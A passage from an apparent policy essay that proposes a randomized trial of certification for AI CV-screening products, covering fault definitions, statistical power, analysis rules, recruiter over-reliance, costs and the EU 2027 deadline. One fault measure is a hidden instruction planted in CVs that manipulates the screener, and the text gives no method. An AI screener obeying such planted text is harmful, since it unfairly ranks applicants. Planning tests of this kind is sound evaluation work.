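After a year, a separate team would test every product with new CVs and new attacks. The team would use ordinary employers' accounts, with the employers' consent but without the vendors' knowledge. The main outcome would be the share of products with a serious fault, defined in advance as either an impact ratio clearly below 0.80 for any occupation or a hidden instruction that works on more than five of 50 CVs.

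If certification reduced the share of products with a serious fault from 50% to 25%, a study with 60 products in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would require almost 400 products in each group, and there may not be that many willing vendors.

The researchers should keep every vendor in its original group for the analysis, even those that fail or drop out. Otherwise the certified group would contain only the vendors that passed, and the selection problem would return. The researchers should also track what recruiters do. A recruiter who trusts a certified product may stop reading the CVs it rejects, so certification could improve the software and still increase the number of qualified applicants who don't get an interview.

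Certifying 60 products would cost $7.2 million at the $120,000 assumed earlier for a full test. If an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and a final test each cost $30,000, the other 60 audits and the 180 final tests would add another $7.2 million, for a total of $14.4 million. That is a lot for a university but modest for a government about to make thousands of companies pay for assessments.

The EU's requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, which gives it a cheaper way to gather some evidence. Researchers could test the same hiring products a few months before that date and again a year later. They would then know whether the products had become less biased and harder to manipulate. Without a randomly chosen comparison group, however, they couldn't separate the law's effect from general improvements in language models.
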